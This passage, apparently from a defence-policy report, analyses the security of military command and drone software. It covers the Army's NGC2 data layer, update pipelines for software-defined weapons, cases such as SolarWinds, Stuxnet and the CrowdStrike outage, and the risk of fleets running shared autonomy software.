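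The Army's large programme in this field is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. In June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer for it, software that collects information from many systems and makes it available to all of them. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), the layer combines Lattice, from the drone and software company Anduril, with Foundry, from the data-analysis company Palantir, and a platform from a smaller firm, Raft. Anduril leads the work, and its contract of 30 September 2026 could be worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The Army has also hired nine other companies to write applications that run on the common layer, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps* gives the end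 of 2027 as the target for equipping I Corps, the headquarters for Army forces in the Pacific.

A common layer directly addresses the problem of stovepiped systems. Anduril argues that it lets the Army add a new sensor or weapon without rebuilding everything underneath. But many units then share the same foundation, so a weakness in it may be present in all of them.

Early tests of the prototype worried the Army's security staff. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, describes an internal memo written on 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open every application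 and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no record of what they did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting review. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

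The first fault extends an intruder's reach the most, because if every account can open everything, a spy gains as much from the most junior user's account as from a colonel's. The missing records are nearly as serious, since without them the Army would have trouble finding out which account an intruder had used. The published passages concern seeing and misusing data, and they do not establish that a user could have retasked weapons.

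Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but this does not rule out faults in the applications running beside it or in how the parts fitted together. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. None of the three replies contradicts Chiulli's description of the prototype as it stood on 5 September. Security reviews are meant to find such faults early, but Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

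The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Congress had considered withholding half of the programme's development money until it had enough proof that the system worked. By the following summer the Army was describing much tighter controls. Officials told Axios in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that every application now goes through code scans and technical review before soldiers use it, and that scanning continues afterwards. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the officials running the programme, and one quarantined application is little evidence of how many others the tools would miss.

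In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers took part in a ten-day exercise with the system in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. According to Axios, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps in case their tablets failed, because they were still learning to use the tablets. A unit that can still fight from a whiteboard has also reduced the dependence that worries Schneider.

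The Pentagon's testing office had given a similar warning about an earlier Army network, WIN-T. It found weaknesses in WIN-T in 2015, and Fortune (2016) reports that the office was concerned these put the whole defence network at risk because so many systems were interconnected.

### Malware on isolated systems

Keeping the systems separate might therefore seem safest. The 1999 book's formula for finding information can also describe break-ins. Suppose two armies have ten systems each, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting into each system, independently of the others. The first army's systems are completely isolated, while in the second army, getting into any one system gives control of all ten. The second army is a worst case, since real networks have some internal barriers.

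| | Ten isolated systems | Ten fully connected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker gets in somewhere | 40% | 40% |
| Average number of systems the attacker controls | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chance that the attacker controls at least five | About 1 in 16,000 | 40% |

Isolation doesn't change the chance here that at least one system is broken into, but it makes a large loss extremely rare. The third row depends heavily on the assumption that the break-ins are independent. If the same technician visits all ten systems, or the same memory stick is used on them, one infection can reach several, and three well-known cases show that this happens.

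In 2008 malware called agent.btz infected the networks of US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that it began with an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. It spread undetected through both unclassified and classified systems, and Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers to date. The malware copied itself onto any drive used in an infected machine, so staff who moved files between separate networks spread it. The military banned flash drives for more than a year, and the clean-up took about 14 months, according to press accounts. Lynn described the result as a foothold for sending data to a foreign power, and he did not report any loss of control over weapons.

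Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the computers controlling centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, even though those computers had no internet connection. Researchers at Symantec found that it could spread through removable drives and local networks. Once it detected the right equipment, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Its makers had signed some of its files with keys stolen from two legitimate technology companies, so Windows accepted them as genuine.

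The gap still made the attackers' work harder. Symantec's researchers concluded that because the target probably had no internet access, the makers had to put all the sabotage instructions into the program in advance. They could not explore the plant's controls remotely and adjust their attack, unlike the attackers on KA-SAT, who could do so once they had reached its management network. Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, most of them in Iran, but its sabotage routine stayed inactive on those without the right equipment.

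In the third case, *Wired* reported in October 2011 that a virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew armed Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. *Wired*'s sources described a program that recorded pilots' keystrokes and kept returning after technicians removed it. They suspected that it spread through the removable hard drives that crews used to load maps and move video between machines. The Air Force replied that the malware was a common type that steals login details, that it had infected a stand-alone support network, and that the separate system for flying the aircraft had remained secure. *Wired*'s sources and the Air Force disagreed about how close the malware came to the cockpits, but neither claimed that anyone else took control of a drone. If the Air Force was right, the malware got into the support network despite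 its isolation, but the separation between that network and the flight system kept it away from the controls.

Isolation also makes defenders' work harder. Engineers cannot monitor or repair a disconnected machine remotely, and the agent.btz clean-up took so long partly because staff had to find and treat infected computers and drives across many separate sites. The tools that quarantined the suspicious NGC2 application could act quickly because they were connected to it. An air gap also gives less protection the more often people have to cross it. An attacker has few chances to reach a missile battery whose software changes once a year, but a drone force that needs new software every few weeks has to open the gap each time, and the memory card or laptop that carries the new version can also carry malware.

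## The power to rewrite weapons through software updates

A weapon is software-defined if its owner can change what it does after delivery by replacing code, without rebuilding the hardware. An update can give a drone the ability to recognise a new vehicle overnight, or remove its ability to recognise an old one, whereas an ordinary artillery shell behaves in its tenth year as it did in its first. An army that carries new code across an air gap every few weeks is usually maintaining software-defined weapons.

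The US Air Force applies this idea by buying the airframes and software of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft separately. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, two companies build the first airframes and six compete to supply the software. All must follow a government-owned design standard, so that code from any of the six can move between aircraft. The Air Force can therefore drop a poor software supplier without scrapping any aircraft. It expects to choose a primary supplier for the first batch by summer 2027, and that company's updates would then reach most of the batch.

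### Why armies want frequent updates

Enemy jamming is the most pressing reason to update weapons through software, because an owner who cannot change a weapon quickly cannot counter new jamming. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and about 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

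Targets change too. A recognition program trained on pictures of ordinary tanks may miss one whose crew has welded a metal shed over it. Units also invent new tactics, such as flying lower or attacking in pairs, and the autonomy software has to support them.

According to Urbanski's RUSI commentary, Ukraine's developers work in cycles of weeks. At least some developers on the Russian side keep a similar pace. In *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, Shakirov describes a volunteer group that modifies the software of Chinese-made DJI drones for Russian troops. The group issued its first version in the summer of 2023 and had reached version 53 two years later. If it released every version in between, it averaged about one every two weeks.

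### American rules for faster release

American officials have spent the past two years trying to approach that speed. In March 2025 Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), which made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred way to buy software for both office systems and weapons. Programmes on the pathway are expected to deliver something within a year, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of how the US military approves software. The Department of Defense's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) confirmed that summer that the pathway can serve "every system type". The preference is now standing policy under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026 and covers software throughout its life. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software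 Policy* reports that the instruction specifically calls for using the pathway.

Even when the American military buys software quickly, it cannot use it without an authorization to operate, a senior official's formal decision that the system's security risks are acceptable. The official traditionally judged the system as it stood on one date. Significant later changes could require another review, but the rules did not define "significant" precisely. In 2018 an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run obtained a continuous authorization, under which the official approves the pipeline, meaning the machines and procedures that build, test and release the software. Developers can then release new versions without a new authorization for each. In 2024 the Pentagon set department-wide criteria for continuous authorization, requiring constant monitoring, active defence and security work throughout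 development.

Continuous authorization gives more power to whoever runs the pipeline. An intruder no longer has to get each corrupted version past an official and needs only to control a pipeline that the official has already approved. The 2026 instruction therefore requires the armed services to treat pipelines as critical infrastructure and to protect them in proportion to the missions that depend on them. The old reviews also gave less protection than they appeared to. Carroll describes assessors who didn't understand the software and checked paperwork instead, which she calls "compliance theater". Speeding up such reviews may lose little security, but an approved pipeline still leaves fewer people in control of releases.

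The reforms are unfinished. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new scheme for managing security risk, based on continuous monitoring. Carroll expects it to help cloud-based applications most and is unsure whether it will help drone swarms, which run on hardware in the field. A law for the 2026 fiscal year adds deadlines for authorization decisions and requires officials to justify delays in writing.

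The Software Fast Track has moved slowly. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) set a 90-day sprint to write clear security requirements and a faster way to verify that software meets them. MeriTalk reported that officials meant to draft the framework by the end of July 2025. In December the department published a summary of more than 400 industry responses. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*, the plan now relies on standard tools, outside assessors and automated checks. Companies warned that older systems, some with code from the 1990s, would struggle to qualify.

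The Army's Project Gatekeeper, launched on 23 October 2026, scans code that companies submit and prepares evidence for the authorizing official. The Army claims that this cuts evaluation from months to minutes, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. Gabriele Chiulli, now acting chief information officer, presented the project. A year earlier, his memo had called the Army's new command network "very high risk." An earlier MeriTalk report, *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*, says that officials will still decide whether to accept the risk, so the claimed time savings apply to the technical evaluation and not to the whole approval process.

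### From source code to a flying drone

The hypothetical fleet of 10,000 drones, 6,000 running vendor A's software and 4,000 running vendor B's, shows where power lies along the update path. Suppose the enemy jams the radio band that vendor A's drones use, and vendor A prepares version 12 of its software, which moves them to another band.

Vendor A's programmers begin by changing the source code. Any of them could slip in a rule that makes the drone ignore a certain kind of vehicle. The company's records show who changed each line, and a second programmer who reviews the changes may ask why a radio fix affects target recognition. A change disguised as an ordinary mistake is much harder to spot. If AI tools wrote part of the code, the instruction treats that part as "unverified input". Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so that investigators can trace faulty code to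 its origin, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

Much of version 12 will come from outside the company, including free libraries for tasks such as compressing video. The people who maintain a library can change every product that uses it. If vendor B's software contains the same library, a corrupted release could reach all 10,000 drones, even though the two vendors appear independent. The instruction requires a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program, including those that other components depend on. With this list, the army can quickly find which drones carry a bad library, but only after someone discovers that the library is bad. Companies also told the Pentagon that nobody could manage the volume of these lists without automation.

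Whoever runs the build machines can add code that does not appear in the source, so people reviewing the source will not see it. A second team can detect such code by rebuilding the software independently and comparing the results.

Testers run version 12 in simulators and on a few real drones. They cannot change the software, but a dishonest tester or a hacked test system can report a false pass. In an automated pipeline, the person who edits the list of tests has much the same power, since deleting one test that a bad version would fail may be enough to let it through. Repeating the tests elsewhere would expose a false result, but not code that misbehaves only under a condition no tester thought to try.

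An official then approves the version and the holder of the key signs it. If someone has deceived or bribed them, the drones will accept the corrupted package as genuine. The key holder's log may reveal the problem if somebody compares its signatures with the versions officials remember approving.

Software updates are increasingly distributed from one place. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a trial with the drone software company Shield AI in which developers sent autonomy software from the cloud directly to vehicles. The central system notified each vehicle of a new version, and the vehicle downloaded it from online storage. AWS lists central control of large fleets among the benefits, and argues that updating by hand is slow and error-prone. It adds that vehicles become more secure because all of them run the latest version. That is true when the latest version repairs a flaw, but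 a corrupt version would also reach every vehicle. The trial was a proof of concept, and AWS said the two companies were moving it towards production.

The operator of the update server can send an update to some drones and withhold it from others. An inventory of the version running on every drone would show this, but corrupted software can report a false version number. A technician with a separate reader can check a sample of drones by computing a fingerprint of the installed code and comparing it with that of the approved code.

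A technician may also install the update from a laptop. If the laptop is corrupted, it can affect the drones it plugs into, perhaps a few dozen a day. If the drones install the update themselves over a network, nobody is beside them to notice anything odd.

Finally, the drone starts using the new version, either at its next restart or at a set time. Whoever sets that time could make 6,000 drones restart during a battle, which would disable them for a while even if the software were flawless. Approved code may also contain functions that stay inactive until an operator changes a setting. Someone who can change settings across the fleet can alter its behaviour without sending new code, so a careful army checks and logs settings in the same way as software.

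### The SolarWinds update

The best-known corrupted software update was to Orion, a program made by the American company SolarWinds that monitors the office networks of large organisations, including US government agencies. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the machines that built Orion. The security company CrowdStrike found that the intruders' program waited for a build to begin, replaced one source file with an altered copy and restored the original afterwards. Programmers reading the stored code therefore saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the corrupted product with its real key.

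Customers began receiving the corrupted versions in March 2020, and SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 installed one. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had exploited nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later estimated that they had hacked fewer than 100 customers through Orion. The counts may differ partly because the intruders also got in by other routes. By either count, they exploited fewer than 1% of the customers that had installed a corrupted version.

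Most of this gap was the intruders' choice. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent a message identifying its network. The intruders picked the networks worth spying on and left the others alone, in some cases sending the hidden code a command to shut down. Each further break-in took skilled people's time and risked discovery. Some copies of Orion also ran on machines that could not reach the internet, so the hidden code there could not contact the intruders.

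The figure of 18,000 therefore measures how far the update reached, and the intruders used it in about 100 places. The difference offers an army little reassurance, because a spy holds back to remain unnoticed for years, whereas someone who wants to ground an enemy's drones on the first day of a war has every reason to use the whole reach at once. Disabling many drones also takes far less labour than reading many organisations' email, since the same instruction works on all of them. Cutting off the drones' route to the intruder would stop him choosing targets as he went along, but code written in advance could still act without contact, as Stuxnet did.

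The way the operation was discovered is also discouraging. The security company FireEye exposed it in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network, after staff noticed that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account. Customers had had the hidden code for about nine months by then. It was discovered through the intruders' later activity at FireEye, one of the few organisations they had chosen to exploit.

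### The attack on Russian drone software

In July 2025 somebody attacked the distribution system of Russian Hackers for the Front, the Russian volunteer group with 53 versions of its software. The modified software, named 1001, removes the manufacturer's limits on height, distance and forbidden areas, and helps drones cope with false satellite signals. Technicians at service centres install it on each drone in person, using laptops prepared by the group. These laptops, known as terminals, apparently fetch new versions from the group's servers. The group does not offer the software for download. According to Shakirov, there were more than 400 centres by August 2024.

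The group itself reported the attack on Telegram. It said intruders had entered its servers, put a false message on the terminals and switched the servers off. The group then told centres across Russia to stop using the terminals. Nobody outside the group has published technical evidence, but this part of its account is probably true, since it would have known that its own service had stopped and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

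The group's assurance that nobody altered the software is weaker. At first it called the chance of hidden code extremely low, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. It later said it had verified the software installed during the week before the attack. That check would reveal little about an intruder who had arrived a month earlier, and the group had good reason to reassure its users. But an intruder who had planted hidden code would have had good reason to stay undetected, not to put a message on every terminal.

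The figures for the size of the operation also come from the group itself. It claimed 100,000 modified drones in August 2024, 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Sam Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, has questioned such figures as impossible to verify. Shakirov finds them plausible because they work out at about 500 to 560 drones a day, or one or two for each centre. At that rate, the attack could have delayed about 500 drones for each day the terminals stayed off, minus any that technicians modified with rival software. It remains unclear how long the stoppage lasted and whether it affected Russian units. Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote, and his suggestion that Ukrainian intelligence was responsible is an educated guess.

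Kyiv Post reported a Ukrainian military intelligence claim that an attack on the servers behind another Russian modification project had cut off Russian troops' access to their drones. Shakirov describes much more limited effects from what appears to be the same attack, in February 2024. Users could not update their controllers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the servers with traffic. In July 2025, a different attack hit Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker. The attackers claimed that thousands of drones would not reach the front, while the company insisted that it was working normally, and The Record could not verify the claims.

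These accounts show that a drone force can lose its supply of new software through a handful of servers, but none shows anyone rewriting the software on a drone. They also suggest that, at 560 installations a day, the intruders in the July case would have needed 30 days undetected to put a corrupted version on nearly 17,000 newly modified drones, plus any older ones that came back for an update.

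### Reducing reach and the price of delay

Installing updates by cable slows the spread of a bad version. If 40 technicians can each update 20 drones a day, vendor A's 6,000 drones take seven and a half days, whereas a network might deliver the package to every connected drone within an hour. The army therefore has about a week in which somebody may notice a fault and stop the work. The terminals still take their software from a central server, so installing by cable delays a bad version but does not detect it.

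A staged rollout creates the same kind of delay on purpose. Vendor A's new version might go to 60 drones first, then to 600, and to the rest only if those fly normally. Suppose version 12 contains a fault that appears in one flight out of a hundred. If each of the 60 drones makes five flights, the chance that the fault appears at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights, the chance falls to about 3 percent. For malicious code that waits for a certain date, it is zero until that date. The Orion code would have passed a staged rollout of several months. The stages also give no protection if an intruder on the update server can skip them, so something else must enforce the schedule. For example, each drone could be programmed not to install a version until a separate office confirms the earlier stage.

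Another safeguard is to delay activation. For example, drones might receive version 12 on Monday but keep running version 11 until Thursday, which gives a second team time to check the package by rebuilding it and commanders time to cancel the change. The delay helps only if someone does the checking and the new package cannot reset the clock that controls the delay.

Drones in storage or far from a workshop miss updates, so after a few months a fleet may be running four or five software versions at once, which engineers call version drift. This gives some accidental protection, because corrupted code introduced in version 12 cannot affect a drone still on version 10. But that drone keeps every flaw that versions 11 and 12 repaired, and it may be unable to exchange messages with drones running newer versions. Few commanders would choose version drift as a defence, since they would no longer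 know what their own weapons can do.

If a bad update gets through, the army can try to roll drones back to an earlier version. Engineers have to keep the rollback function in a part of the drone that updates cannot change, because malicious code could otherwise remove it. The Russian software 1001 is a simple example of the problem. Shakirov reports that nobody could return a drone to the manufacturer's original software after installing it. Rollback also creates a risk, because an intruder could order drones back to an old version with a known flaw. Designers therefore usually make devices refuse older versions. An army can still restore old code by signing it again as a new release, so that drones go back only with fresh approval.

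These measures also slow down legitimate repairs. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because known fixes were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting authorization. This is one person's belief, and the study does not identify the events. Still, delay is dangerous because an enemy may also know about a flaw and could exploit it until the fix is installed.

Jamming can put a commander under strong pressure to release an update quickly. Suppose, as a rough example, that it destroys 1 percent of vendor A's unrepaired drones each day. The army would lose about 570 of the 6,000 by holding version 12 back for ten days. If a malicious version would destroy all 6,000 and checkers were certain to catch it during the wait, waiting would save drones on average only if version 12 had more than about a 10 percent chance of being malicious. No army has reason to think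 that one update in ten is malicious, so a commander who counts only lost drones should release it at once. Waiting is easier to justify if the intruder could turn the drones on their owners. If that were ten times as bad as losing them, the threshold would be about 1 percent for a ten-day wait and about 0.1 percent for a one-day wait, although checkers would catch less in a day.

An army can therefore reasonably set different waiting times for different changes. A new table of radio frequencies could go out within hours, while code that selects targets or decides whose orders to accept could wait for a second team to rebuild it and then roll out slowly. The drone has to reject any package sent by the fast route that changes anything except radio settings, because an intruder could otherwise label every change a radio fix.

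## Shared autonomy software and failures that strike a whole fleet

If every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, the whole fleet can fail at once even when no one has broken into it. In February 2007, a group of US Air Force F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan when several of their computer systems crashed at the International Date Line. All the jets had the same code, so they all hit the same fault. Don Sheppard, a retired Air Force general who described the episode on CNN, said the pilots could not restart the systems and followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

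A software monoculture is a fleet in which most vehicles run the same software and so share its flaws. Such a fleet can go years without a common-mode failure like that of the F-22s, because a shared flaw does no harm until the vehicles meet the condition that triggers it. If they meet it on different days, they fail one by one and engineers get some warning. Vehicles with different software can also fail together, for example if they all rely on the same satellite signal or digital map.

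### How far makers share software

Anduril sells both command software and autonomy software under the name Lattice. By the company's account in Defense Advancement's *Battle Exercise Demonstrations for Simultaneous Command and Control Software*, more than 100 operators used Lattice in a 2024 exercise to run seven types of uncrewed boat, three types of aircraft and an undersea vehicle. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a later trial of Lattice on a 368-ton ship, together with a Korean shipbuilder's navigation software. Defense Daily's *Hermeus Selects Anduril’s Mission Autonomy Platform For Unmanned Supersonic Aircraft* reports that Hermeus has chosen Lattice for the uncrewed supersonic aircraft it is developing. Lattice is also part of the Army's common data layer.

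Shield AI describes its autonomy software, Hivemind, as an AI pilot. Shield AI (2026) announced in May that the Pentagon had picked Hivemind for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone meant to fly in large numbers, with one operator commanding a swarm. The company says four other aircraft have used the software: Anduril's uncrewed jet, a Navy test aircraft, an Airbus helicopter and the Hornet, made by the European company Destinus.

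Auterion, a company with offices in the United States and Europe, supplies software to many drone makers but builds no large fleet of its own. It sells a small computer that makers fit to their drones so they can keep following a target after losing the link to the operator. In July 2025 it announced a Pentagon contract to send 33,000 of these kits to Ukraine. Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, also started PX4, a free flight-control program. Many other makers use PX4, so a flaw in it could affect drones whose makers have never dealt with Auterion.

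The German company Helsing is taking a similar approach. In 2025 its Centaur software flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter with a human pilot aboard, and Helsing has since presented its own uncrewed jet. The largest claimed example of shared software is still the Russian volunteers' modified software for Chinese-made DJI drones, which by their own unverified count was installed on 250,000 drones.

A shared brand name is limited evidence of a software monoculture. The version of Lattice that steers a boat may share only part of its code with the version that flies a jet, and companies rarely publish how much. A flaw in how Lattice avoids other vessels would not affect an aircraft, but a flaw in the code that passes messages between vehicles might affect both. To find out which vehicles a flaw affects, a buyer therefore needs the software bill of materials for each type of vehicle.

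### Six vendors and one primary provider

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is the most deliberate American attempt to avoid dependence on one software company. All six competing vendors must follow a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that each aircraft has its own flight autonomy, which keeps it flying safely, while the mission autonomy acts as the pilot. When a human tells the aircraft to take off, the mission software makes the flight software do it. A-GRA requires the two to be able to connect.

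Tests suggest that the division works. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, in February 2026 the software company RTX Collins was testing its product on General Atomics' aircraft while Shield AI tested Hivemind on Anduril's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that on 24 February Anduril's aircraft flew with Hivemind and then switched to Lattice without landing. Engineers had prepared that aircraft with both programs, so the flight shows that a switch is possible but is weaker evidence of how quickly a squadron could make one in a war.

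Four months later the Air Force put six vendors on contract, but it funded only Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI to speed up their software over six months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the Air Force will then cut the field to one or two companies for another six months before naming the primary provider for the first batch, Increment 1. In late September the programme's head, Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, was already describing the next cut as close, according to Shephard's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

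The fleet could therefore have much less software variety than the contract allows. The U.S. Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Suppose 135 of 150 run the primary provider's software and the other 15 run a second company's. Ecologists measure variety by dividing one by the sum of the squares of each species' share. Six vendors with equal shares would score 6, but a 90/10 split scores 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. By this measure the fleet would be close to a monoculture, although six companies could legally supply it.

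The Air Force can license software from any of the six vendors at any time during the six-year contract, so it has a fallback. But a vendor that has lost the competition has little reason to update its program for every change to the aircraft, and pilots who have never flown alongside that program will not trust it. The Air Force also pays the full licence fee only for software that meets pilots' needs. This is a sensible way to get good software, but it rewards one winner and pays no one to keep a backup ready.

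A losing vendor can come back, however, as Anduril did. The company learned in mid-2025 that the Air Force had not chosen it for the next stage of prototyping. It rebuilt its software outside the programme, flew it the following February, and was one of the three funded vendors by June, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. But Anduril also builds one of the two aircraft and had other customers for Lattice, so its return is weak evidence that the other vendors would do the same.

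The two airframes provide more dependable variety, because the Air Force is buying both. In April 2026 a General Atomics aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, and that type did not fly again for about six weeks, until it had a software fix. If the same thing happened in service, the Air Force could still use Anduril's aircraft. The Air Force had fired missiles from both types by December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Having two airframes protects against faults in either one's own flight software, but if both ran the same mission software, a fault in it could ground them together. Only a second mission program protects against that.

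A-GRA is itself shared, so if the standard is ambiguous about, say, what an aircraft should do when two commands arrive at once, several vendors may settle on the same bad answer. Contracts in other programmes can also add up to an unplanned monoculture. If Shield AI won Increment 1, its software, which already flies cheap attack drones, would also fly most of the Air Force's uncrewed jets. If Anduril won, its Lattice software would be in the jets, the Army's data layer and much of the defence against enemy drones.

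### The idled boats and the CrowdStrike outage

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in a test when boats running Lattice rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number affected at more than a dozen. The Wall Street Journal first reported the incident that November, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and "continuous operational security violations" and wrote that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned that lives could be lost unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately.

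The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault, which it said engineers fixed before testing resumed. The company added that large trials are the right place for faults to appear because they join systems built on different assumptions, and that such setbacks are a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests it runs each year. Its account is compatible with the sailors' objections, which concerned the company's behaviour as well as the fault. Anduril did not explain in that reply why so many boats failed together.

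Idling is a reasonable response for one boat that receives an input it can't accept, because stopping is safer than continuing on a guess. But a dozen boats idling together become a field of obstacles. Designers usually choose a safe response with a single vehicle in mind, so they can miss what happens when the whole fleet responds that way at once. One drone that lands when it can't interpret its inputs is harmless, but if a thousand did so in enemy territory, the enemy would capture them.

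The boats were few and the Navy was only testing them. The best example of a large-scale failure is civilian. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protective software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The fault was accidental, unlike the one planted in the SolarWinds update.

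CrowdStrike later reported that its software expected 20 values, but the new file made it look for a twenty-first. The software read past the end of its data, and because it ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. A checking program should have caught the mismatch, but it also had a bug.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed. Those that were switched off the whole time were unaffected, as drones in storage would be. Many of the crashed computers failed again each time they started, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each one. About 97 percent of the company's Windows installations were working again six days later, which is a good recovery for office computers but would be a very long time for an army to be without its drones.

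Many customers ran a slightly older version of CrowdStrike's program so that others would discover the faults in a new one. This didn't protect them, because the setting applied only to the program itself and CrowdStrike classed the faulty file as content. A fast route for small changes can let a fault past such precautions. An army that lets new radio tables skip its usual waiting period needs to be sure that a malformed table cannot crash the program that reads it. Testing each table on a few drones for an hour would catch this kind of fault, and CrowdStrike promised staged releases for such files afterwards.

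Apple and Linux computers kept working because the faulty file went only to Windows machines. An airline that used a mix of systems would have kept part of its service if the surviving computers could do the work of those that crashed. The same condition applies to a fleet with two kinds of drone. If only vendor A's drones can find targets and only vendor B's can strike them, losing either kind stops the whole operation.

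### Do different programs fail separately?

The modern argument over software monoculture began with Windows. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Bace, Gutmann and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance let a single worm, a program that copies itself between computers, spread to most of the world's machines. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. An association of Microsoft's competitors published the paper, which made it easy to criticize, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Under the same rule, a primary provider could supply the autonomy software for no more than 75 of the Air Force's first 150 uncrewed jets.

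Birman and Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), replied that the case against monoculture, or running the same software everywhere, was too simple because attackers exploit different kinds of weakness. Some attacks depend on a badly configured system, and an organisation that runs one product can configure it well everywhere. Others exploit flaws in the code itself, and a monoculture does make these attacks worse. Birman and Schneider proposed keeping one product but automatically varying each copy, for instance by shuffling where it stores things in memory, so that an attack built for one copy fails on the next.

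Automatically varying each copy of the software takes little effort, and drone makers have good reason to do it. But every varied copy still does the same thing, so if the program mishandles a date or accepts malicious code with a genuine signature, every copy will do so. Variation therefore does little to prevent accidents like the F-22's and nothing to stop an attacker who has captured a signing key.

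Having separate teams write separate programs should do better, but by less than one might expect. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and the others succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 130 times expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

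Different students made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they had copied from each other. The experiment used students and one small problem, so the tenfold excess can't be assumed to hold for drones. But professional teams also read the same specification, learn the same methods and find the same cases difficult.

Engineers who study nuclear plants use a simple calculation called the beta-factor model to account for shared causes of failure. Suppose each of two systems fails with probability *Q*, and a fraction *β* of those failures comes from a cause that strikes both. The chance that both fail is then roughly *βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)². The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both fail independently at the same time.

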